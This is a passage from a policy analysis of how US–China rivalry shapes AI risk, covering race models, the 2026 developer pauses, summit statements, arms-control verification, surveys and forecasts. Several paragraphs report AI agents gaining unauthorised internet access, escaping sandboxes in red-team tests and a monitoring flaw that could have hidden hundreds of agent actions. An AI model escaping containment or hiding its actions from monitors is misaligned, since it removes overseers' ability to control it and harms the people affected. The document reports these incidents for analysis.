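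A setback in this game also harms only the player who caused it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm other people too. If a setback could also hurt their opponent, players who care about others might be more careful, while selfish players might take more risks because part of the harm would fall on someone else. Officials deciding for a whole country, with advisers and weeks to think, may behave differently from either kind of player.

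Researchers can also vary rivalry by changing how people see their rival. In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* (2026), 1,395 people took turns raising a bid or conceding. Some read that their opponent was human, and others that it was an optimising machine. People bid more aggressively against an opponent labelled human, so a description can change how hard people compete even when the rules stay the same. Bidding is not a choice about safety, but researchers could combine this method with the AI race by telling some players that they faced a hostile state and others that they faced an ally.

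Simulated races between AI agents are unreliable evidence of how a human government would behave, although language models would be much cheaper players than people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), AI agents played a similar race with two to five competitors. Seven model versions behaved very differently from one another, and models that could recall the rules were sometimes poor at keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic could change their later choices under the same rules.

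### What developers and governments have done

AI developers face real consequences for their decisions, so their conduct is potentially better evidence than any game. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This fits the race models, but a company can drop a promise and still behave carefully. The change shows which options Anthropic wanted to keep open, and only its later decisions can show whether it takes more risks. Similarly, clauses about rivals in other developers' safety policies are evidence that those companies expect pressure, but they are evidence of lower safety effort only if the companies use them.

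Government statements are even easier to make. The Trump administration cites the AI race as a reason to deregulate, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds similar reasoning on the Chinese side. The paper cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient rules may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Chinese official Wu Zhaohui said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, which the paper reads as an implicit warning against strict rules. But Wu called for global cooperation in the same remarks, and American chip restrictions give China another reason to assert an equal right to AI.

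Several pauses in 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that rivalry leaves no room for caution. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while testing safeguards on a smaller scale. The company acted after its AI agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

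OpenAI said stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Help Net Security reports that a new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after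 the pause began. Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer.

The pauses show that a developer can slow down while it has rivals, but not how much longer it would have slowed down without rivals. They were also short compared with the American lead over China. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about an eighth of a seven-month lead. Even if they had delayed every American model by 25 days, China would still have been about six months behind. A competing American company might be only weeks behind, so the pauses are better evidence about commercial pressure than about pressure from China. Anthropic's pause weakens even that evidence, because a developer loses less ground by delaying when a competitor is also slowing down.

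OpenAI had other reasons to stop. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position might pause even if it cared only about profits, because it has to consider lawsuits, customers and regulators. In the race models, by contrast, a reckless developer has little to lose until the final disaster. Smaller accidents may make real developers more careful than the models predict, if the accidents are visible and somebody holds the developer responsible.

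A pause can also improve safety less than it appears to if the developer later makes up for the lost time. In Gan's model of three competing companies, making safety work more productive leads the companies to race faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Nobody has shown that OpenAI made up for lost time after 1 October. To check, a researcher would have to compare its testing and release speed in the following months with those before the pause.

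The Straits Times reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in 2026. AI agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The weaknesses could have resulted from haste or from the ordinary difficulty of securing a new kind of system.

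### Separating China from other pressures

A company might shorten its safety tests because it fears China or another American company, or because a new administration has stopped asking for the tests. These pressures tend to change together, so it is hard to know how much each contributes. An administration that is hostile to China may also dislike regulation, and a strong new Chinese model can both alarm officials in Washington and take customers from American companies.

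The summer of 2026 shows why the effect of rivalry is hard to isolate. Moonshot released its strong Kimi K3 model in July. If rivalry with China reduces safety effort, American developers should have become less careful in the following weeks. But the attack on Hugging Face also took place in July, and OpenAI became more careful in August. The effect of the attack may have outweighed a real effect of Chinese competition, or competition may have had no effect. It is impossible to tell which from a single case.

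Developers' explanations are not enough, because "we must beat China" is a useful argument for a company that wants to avoid regulation, whether or not its leaders believe it. Messages written before a decision became public would be more informative. If a company's managers discussed only an American competitor while deciding to shorten a test, and mentioned China only when speaking to Congress, China was probably an excuse. A lawsuit or official investigation might reveal such messages, but these cases would tend to involve companies already in trouble.

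Positions that cost a company money are also more credible than those that save it money. A chip maker that cited China in opposing safety rules would be more convincing if it also supported limits on its own sales to China. For governments, a researcher could compare AI policy with policy in industries where China is not a serious competitor. If an administration removed safety rules just as quickly in those industries, fear of China would explain little of its AI policy.

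A law requiring every American developer to run the same test would better separate commercial pressure from pressure to compete with China. It would remove most of the commercial pressure against the test but leave the pressure from China, whose developers would not have to run it. If companies stopped objecting once the law bound them all, their objections had probably been mainly commercial. Continued objections would be harder to interpret, because the test would still cost money and companies might cite China to avoid paying for it.

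Researchers would also need records of safety effort: how many days, how many people and how much computing power each test took, and whether managers released a model despite a warning. They could then compare testing before and after a Chinese release, an American release or a diplomatic crisis. They could also check whether developers cut testing most in areas where Chinese models were close behind. Hacking would be a useful contrast because Kimi K3 lagged much more there than on general tests.

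The small number of cases would still be a problem. Suppose developers test a new model for 60 days on average, with a standard deviation of 20 days, and tension with China shortens this by ten days. A researcher would need about 63 releases from tense periods and 63 from calm ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A handful of laboratories would take years to produce that many comparable releases. Records of individual tests would supply more cases, because each release involves many tests, but tests of the same model are not independent of one another. The outside auditors that the White House accord calls for could collect these records if the companies agreed to share them.

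## Measuring the capacity to coordinate from the record of agreements

The record of past agreements is the best evidence of when rivalry prevents a new one. The record is long for nuclear weapons but short for AI. It is easier to interpret if researchers split coordination capacity into five parts that they can observe separately.

| Part | What a researcher can count | How the count can mislead |
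|---|---|---|
| A shared interest in limiting the danger | Joint statements that name the danger | Vague wording can hide disagreement |
| Working channels | Meetings held, named contacts, alerts sent | Leaders can meet often and settle little |
| Means of checking compliance | Inspection methods in use or ready for use | A method may exist only on paper |
| A credible response to breaches | Penalties, and past breaches that led to one | A lack of penalties may mean a lack of breaches |
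| Participation by the states that matter | Signatures, weighted by each state's share of AI development | Signatories can leave |

A shared interest makes states willing to agree, while inspection methods and trained officials make them able to. Willingness and ability need separate measures because states can have one without the other. The United States and Russia had the ability to limit their nuclear weapons, after decades of learning to count each other's, but lacked the will. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that New START, the treaty that limited those weapons, expired in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a case of willingness without ability. Most of the world agreed to ban these weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme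 after signing it.

Averaging the scores for willingness and ability would hide the difference between them. Two states that scored 0.9 on willingness and 0.1 on ability would average 0.5, the same as two states that scored 0.5 on both. Multiplying the scores gives 0.09 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, which is more sensible for an agreement that needs both. But some agreements don't need every kind of ability. Two governments can run a telephone hotline without inspectors, so a score for coordination capacity means little unless the researcher specifies the agreement.

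### Signatures at the AI summits

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and most of those attending signed a joint statement at each. For each statement, the last column of the table gives the combined share of 2024's notable AI models that came from the United States (64.5 percent) and China (24.2 percent), counting each country only if it signed.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Share of notable models |
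|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | 89% |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | 65% |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed | 24% |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed | 89% |

Between the Seoul and Paris summits, the number of signatories roughly doubled, but the share of AI development represented by signatories among the two leading countries fell by more than half. An agreement signed by every country except the United States would still leave out almost two-thirds of notable models. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of participation by the states that lead AI development.

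Signing these statements also commits a state to very little. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes between declaring a shared aim and acting on it together. The Seoul ministerial statement only reaffirmed a common intention, whereas the American and British AI safety institutes tested models together. A count of signatures would still score the Seoul statement at 28 and the joint tests at two.

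Easy promises also attract more signatories than hard ones. The Bletchley statement warned that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. The New Delhi statement, which was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, had about three times as many signatories. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states usually comply with their treaties partly because they sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance is therefore weak evidence that the same states could keep an agreement that required them to change their behavior substantially.

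A researcher could correct for this by counting only promises that others can check and that require the signatory to give something up. In Seoul, for example, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangers would make them hold back a model. Bucknall and colleagues report that 13 developers without a published framework agreed to publish one by the Paris summit. Anyone can check whether a company met that deadline, although publishing a framework is much easier than following it.

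Membership of networks and treaties shows a similar pattern. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States but not China. The United States, but not China, also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI that year, though the convention doesn't cover national defence. The clearest case of joint work is the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as a collaboration between 30 countries, including the United States and China. A shared report can help rivals agree about the danger, but it doesn't limit what they build.

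### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the presidents also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise, but the White House's account of the meeting mentioned only the decision to use the weapons. On that reading, either side may still use AI in the warning systems that inform the decision. The statement is good evidence of a shared interest, but neither president had wanted to hand the decision to a machine, so they probably gave nothing up by making it.

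The Geneva talks do not seem to have become a lasting channel. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had held a "first" dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. A researcher who counted both meetings would record growing cooperation, even though the two governments had in effect started again.

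Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no date for the channel to open and did not specify which incidents would trigger its use or what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff. Because a government can't warn the other about incidents at its own laboratories that it doesn't know of, these steps are better indicators of a working channel than the announcement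 is.

It is unclear whether the next dialogue took place on time. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said it would happen by November. On 21 November, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as forthcoming. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. A generous scorer could count that as an exchange by the deadline, but a stricter one would wait for evidence that officials had settled how the incident channel would work.

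Even if the AI dialogue missed its date, that would not show that the governments were avoiding the subject. They agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, and it first met on 13 November, by video, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both presidents wanted that board and it still took six months to meet, so a delay of a few weeks to the AI dialogue would be unremarkable.

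The understanding in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI covers far more than the nuclear statement of 2024, but the evidence for it is thinner. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it. The evidence comes from a television interview with Bessent. According to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Nor have they said which operations count as major, or whether an officer who approves a list of targets chosen by AI has taken part in the decision.

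Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards on AI. When asked what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. These statements support a positive score for shared interest and a score of zero for the means of checking compliance.

Some specialists think the United States and China can't agree on much more at present. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. He points out that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room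 to approve talks, but Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both explanations depend on the capability gap and on beliefs about it, which friendlier relations would not necessarily change.

### What a general index of cooperation adds

The World Economic Forum has published a *Global Cooperation Barometer* with the consultancy McKinsey since 2024. It combines about 40 measures in five areas: trade and capital, innovation and technology, climate and natural capital, health and wellness, and peace and security. The measures cover both cooperation itself, such as flows of goods or data across borders, and outcomes that cooperation should improve, such as deaths in armed conflict. The Forum scales the results so that 2020 equals 1. The January 2026 edition found that overall cooperation had held roughly steady, while peace and security had declined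 most.

A steady Barometer total can hide the change that matters for AI. If the five areas counted equally, a 20 percent fall in peace and security would leave the total unchanged if each of the other four rose by 5 percent. The index also covers the whole world, so trade between Vietnam and Germany can raise it while the United States and China stop talking. Outcomes can also improve for reasons unrelated to cooperation, such as when one side wins a war and the fighting ends. The Barometer gives useful background on whether states in general are cooperating less, but it doesn't measure whether two particular rivals could keep an agreement on AI.

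### Whether hostility prevents agreement

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that hostility is the reason for arms control, which they defined as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive, or cheaper to prepare for. Two enemies can disagree about almost everything and still both want to avoid an accidental war. The United States and Britain have no treaty limiting the nuclear weapons they might use on each other, because neither expects to be attacked by the other.

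Counting agreements can therefore give a misleading measure of the effect of hostility. Friendly states sign few arms control treaties because they don't need them, and the most hostile states may also sign few because they can't reach agreement. A simple correlation between hostility and agreements across all pairs of states could be close to zero, or even positive, as though hostility helped. A fair comparison would include only pairs that share a danger and would gain from limiting it.

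Even among such pairs, agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman note that two states that build up their weapons at the same rate often end up no safer and much poorer, so both should prefer to agree on lower levels. They argue that agreements are rare because the necessary monitoring is dangerous. Each state has to see enough of the other's forces to be sure that it is complying, but an inspector who can confirm that a base holds only ten missiles also learns where they are. If one state needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both want one.

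In this hypothetical example, hostility blocks an agreement only when the means of checking compliance are intrusive. Suppose a state will sign only if it has a 60 percent chance of catching a breach. Each inspection adds 15 percentage points to that chance, but it also adds one point to the chance that a surprise attack on the inspected state would succeed. Four inspections are needed. A state that can tolerate five points of extra danger will allow them, while one that fears its rival more and can tolerate only three will refuse. If satellites provide 30 of the 60 points from a distance, two inspections are enough, and even the more fearful state can sign.

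Coe and Vaynman test their account on three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons but still obstructed inspectors, partly because it feared they would help the United States attack it. By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races in the three cases make up almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The theory therefore addresses a large part of the problem, but it does not necessarily explain 40 percent of arms races. Three cases are few, and in each the states also had other reasons to distrust an agreement.

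The 1963 test ban treaty, made at a time of high tension, fits the account well. In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within ten months, they had set up a hotline and, together with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so a ban on them would have needed inspections on the ground. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered no more than three, and the treaty left underground tests out.

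The Cuban Missile Crisis probably also helped, by making the shared danger obvious. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a report that President Kennedy put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. The same event can therefore increase both hostility and the wish for an agreement. An AI accident that frightened both Washington and Beijing might do this too, unless each blamed the other.

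A failure at a time of low tension also supports Coe and Vaynman. By 2001, negotiators had spent six years on a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The Cold War had been over for a decade, and American relations with Russia were fairly good. In July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats but could expose drug companies' secrets and American research on defence against biological weapons.

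These two cases show that rivals can reach an agreement when tension is high and fail to reach one when it is low, but they can't show how often hostility decides the outcome. New START lapsed while American relations with Russia were very bad, which suggests that it sometimes does. An AI risk model should therefore not treat hostility as a fixed penalty. The penalty should be large if checking an agreement would mean letting a rival's inspectors into secret data centres, and smaller if satellites or tamper-proof devices could do most of the checking.

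### What rivals could share at low risk

Cooperation on AI safety can help a rival, and Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds are least likely to do so. They assess four areas of work for four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

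They judge that it is easier to cooperate on verification research and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. A method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model is unlikely to make anyone's models better. Protocols mostly record what all parties already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because scientists can use the same computers and software to study dangerous systems or to build them. Evaluations can involve secrets, because a useful test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires people who know how such weapons work.

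The US–China talks fit the safer end of this list fairly well. Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident is a matter of protocol. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Explaining how to organise a test reveals little compared with what a joint test of an unreleased American model could reveal.

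Verification research carries risks. Building a device that checks chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and a state that helps to design the device could add a flaw and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

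These grades are judgements about risk. Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate the benefits, so an area can be graded as safe to share because it hardly matters. Verification research is the most interesting of the four because it is relatively safe and would also supply a missing part of coordination capacity. Scientists, at least, seem willing to cooperate. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors.

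### Verification and exit terms in 2026

In nuclear arms control, inspectors can measure something physical. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the SS-20 and the SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, so experts built a device that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system is safe. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not produced evidence of safety that all experts would accept.

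Checking how much computing power a state uses is easier than checking whether its AI is safe, because large data centres are hard to hide. But AI also improves through better algorithms, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify a ban on that kind of research. It cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the new techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight advanced chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

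Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find. It would also need people with rare skills. Scher thinks the researchers who matter probably number in the tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview the most important ones. This advantage would shrink if AI systems took over the research, because a copy of a program is much harder to find than a person.

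Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and software that reviews a company's code and reports only breaches. Such software addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem directly, because inspectors would learn whether the company had complied but not how its models worked. But it would have to be reliable, and an AI reviewer could be tricked. Scher says some of the 28 are not ready for use, and five, such as speeches by leaders in favour of compliance, are not verification in the usual sense. He favours a halt, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

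States may have a right to inspect and never use it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever done so. The convention would therefore get full marks for inspection if a measure counted legal powers, but zero if it counted only the powers used. Part of the reason no member has demanded an inspection may be that the threat of one deters breaches.

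Responses to a breach would be weak under most AI agreements that states could sign now. Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries to limit the computing power used to train a model. Some proposals would let each signatory switch off the others' AI hardware, but he assumes that no such system exists. Without one, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation, which is a weak restraint if it expects advanced AI to make it strong enough to no longer need other countries' trust.

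Governments also want to know how an agreement would end. Finke examined the main treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly specify how one member can leave. An AI agreement needs more, because a state giving up large economic benefits will ask when it can have them back. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out what would make further development safe.

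He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A signatory that gave notice as soon as an outsider began building one would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. About 72 percent of 86 international agreements in an earlier study have notice periods of at least four months. A short notice period makes an agreement easier to sign, but it also lets a state leave legally before the others have had much time to prepare. Negotiators can choose the length of this warning, unlike the response window after a secret breach.

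## Surveys, forecasts and scores assigned by judgement

States have made too few agreements on AI for the record to show how much rivalry adds to the risk, so researchers also ask people to judge it. Respondents can consider factors that nobody has measured, such as the mood in a ministry, but their answers depend on who they are and how the researcher words the question.

### Experts' ratings of competition

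*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the most direct estimate, from a Delphi survey of 272 experts. In late 2025, the experts assessed 24 AI risks, including "competitive dynamics", over the next five years. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Assuming governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave competition an average 16.6 percent chance of a catastrophic result, with a margin of error from 12.0 to 21.6 percent. Its average severity of 3.49 tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

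The 16.6 percent includes catastrophes much smaller than the end of civilisation. A result counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, among other thresholds. A badly tested model that disrupted payment systems for several weeks might pass the second threshold without killing anyone. The survey team acknowledges that its thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. The category also includes races between companies, so states account for only part of the figure.

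The experts also estimated the risks for a world in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell by about ten percentage points to 7 percent, one of the largest drops for any risk. Experts may think competition is relatively easy to manage, but risks that start high also have more room to fall. The drop is not an estimate of what a US–China agreement would achieve, because the survey team deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, and one expert may have pictured a testing law while another pictured a treaty with China.

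The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran a survey that asked about the United States and China by name. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents used a slider to rate how coherent global AI governance would be in 2035, with 100 meaning that all major countries follow common, enforced rules. The average was 32. More than 70 percent thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, and 53 percent thought a US–China conflict would make it more fragmented.

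The treaty result is almost true by definition, because a binding treaty is a set of common rules. The conflict result is more informative but hard to interpret, because the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, combined military conflict and "acute crisis" in one item. Some respondents may have imagined a war and others a week of tension after a collision at sea. The sample also reflects a largely American view of the rivalry, since 84 percent of those who stated their location were in North America and 3 percent were in East Asia and the Pacific.

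### What the public would give up

Public opinion limits what a government can concede to a rival. Polls can measure that limit if they make people choose between competing goals, but most don't. In an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About 80 percent considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September. Most wanted AI development to slow down, and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Both goals could be met if China slowed down too, but the poll doesn't show which one people would give up if it didn't.

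Respondents to a Politico poll faced something closer to a real choice. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Enmity describes this comparison, but a split between yes and no doesn't give a figure for it.

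Wording can make the same public look much less worried about China. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to be first. But the poll described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so people who feared China had good reason to choose it.

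GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier survey experiment that paired each policy with a downside. One statement favoured more investment in military AI even if this worsened an arms race. The other favoured cooperation with China "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". Respondents judged the statements separately, so they could agree with both. To find out which downside people minded more, a pollster would have to make them choose between the two statements.

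Many Americans also think China leads in AI, although benchmarks put the best American models months ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 33 percent weren't sure. Voters who believe their country is behind might support a race that they would oppose if they knew it was ahead. Or they might support it either way, since 43 percent of respondents considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead.

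Morning Consult's *U.S.-China Relations Tracker* (2025) reports a "Fear Gauge" based on monthly surveys of about 1,000 American adults. The gauge is the simple average of five series, which cover concern about economic and military tensions, expectations that each will escalate, and the view of China as unfriendly or an enemy. Only the last resembles a measure of enmity, and a tariff dispute could raise the average without changing it. The average also hides political differences. Between Trump's return to office and August 2025, the gauge rose by 7 points among Democrats and fell by 4 among Republicans. If the two groups were equal in size, their combined figure would have risen by 1.5 points despite the fall among Republicans.

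Evidence from China is scarcer. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, elite Chinese students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. About 26 percent thought AI would develop safely however much the two countries cooperated. Some of these students may become officials, but they don't represent the Chinese public, and people in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster. If Chinese leaders shared the students' ranking, friendlier relations would not solve the problem, because in the RAND model a state that sees little danger in racing may race even when rivalry is low.

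### Forecasts of events between the two countries

A forecaster estimates the chance of a specific event, so others can later check whether it happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project with the forecasting website Metaculus, which supplied forecasters from its professional panel. On US–China tensions, the institute asked whether, before 2028, China would take military action in contested territory and whether an air or sea incident between the two militaries would cause a casualty.

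Forecasting questions about specific events, such as a collision at sea, will have clear answers, but they are narrow. The United States and China could race recklessly towards superintelligence for years without such a collision. Other questions take a long time to settle. Forecasters estimated how likely it was that either country would build a neural network into its nuclear command system before 2028, and the answer depends on what is publicly known in 2038.

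The Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried to connect small forecasting questions to broad trends in a pilot project called Foretell. According to Axios, the project set out three scenarios for technology relations between the United States and China: a tense balance, an easing of tensions, and a breakdown of globalisation. If forecasters expect falling trade in chips and fewer student visas, for example, the third scenario looks more likely. Matching events to scenarios requires judgement, since falling chip sales could also mean that China had begun making its own.

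Careful forecasters can differ widely about Taiwan. Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, put the chance of an attempted Chinese invasion before 2027 at 10.5 percent, with individual forecasts from 4 to 20 percent. If Taiwan formally declared independence, the figure was 22.5 percent, with a range from 10 to 40. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites odds of about 22 percent by the end of 2027 from the prediction market Manifold. This is about twice Sentinel's main figure, but it covers an extra year.

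Even a perfect forecast of a war over Taiwan would not settle whether the war would raise or lower AI risk. An invasion would probably increase hostility, but it would probably also slow AI development because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Wide uncertainty about an event carries over to any estimate that depends on it. In *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, forecasters gave a 34 percent chance that a project led by the US government would be the first to build a very advanced kind of AI, with a 90 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent. An analyst who thought such a project would raise the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points would add 3.4 points on average, with a range of 1.1 to 6.1 points across the interval.

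An analyst should also check whether a survey percentage is a probability or the share of experts who expect an outcome. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed nearly 450 experts in November and December 2025 for its *Global Foresight 2036*. According to The Star's *China could overtake the US economically* (2026), 58 percent of them expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036. If those experts each put the chance at 55 percent and the rest put it at 20 percent, the average probability would be about 40 percent.

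The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the wording of a report on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) after a critic objected to a similar confusion. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the report had presented 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted the share of panellists who would later judge that the world most resembled the "rapid" scenario.

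### Risk with an agreement and without one

The most useful forecast for a risk estimate would be a conditional pair, giving the chance of an AI catastrophe if the United States and China reach an agreement and the chance if they don't. The difference between the two is the implied effect of the agreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a pair of conditional forecasts, but the condition is the pace of AI progress rather than geopolitical competition. In May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid. The paper defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. The implied effect of rapid progress is an increase of 8 percentage points, or fivefold.

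Forecasters on Metaculus considered a US–China AI treaty, but as the outcome to be predicted. They gave it a 1 percent chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5 percent if it didn't. The gap is more likely to reflect the state of US–China relations than an effect of the TikTok decision itself, because a government on good terms with Beijing would be more willing both to leave TikTok alone and to sign a treaty. Only 11 people took part, so one or two of them could have moved the result considerably.

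A pair about the risk itself would have the same problem. In the following invented example, an agreement does not reduce the danger. The two risks are the ones the FRI's experts gave.

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this pace | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of an agreement at this pace | 60% | 20% |
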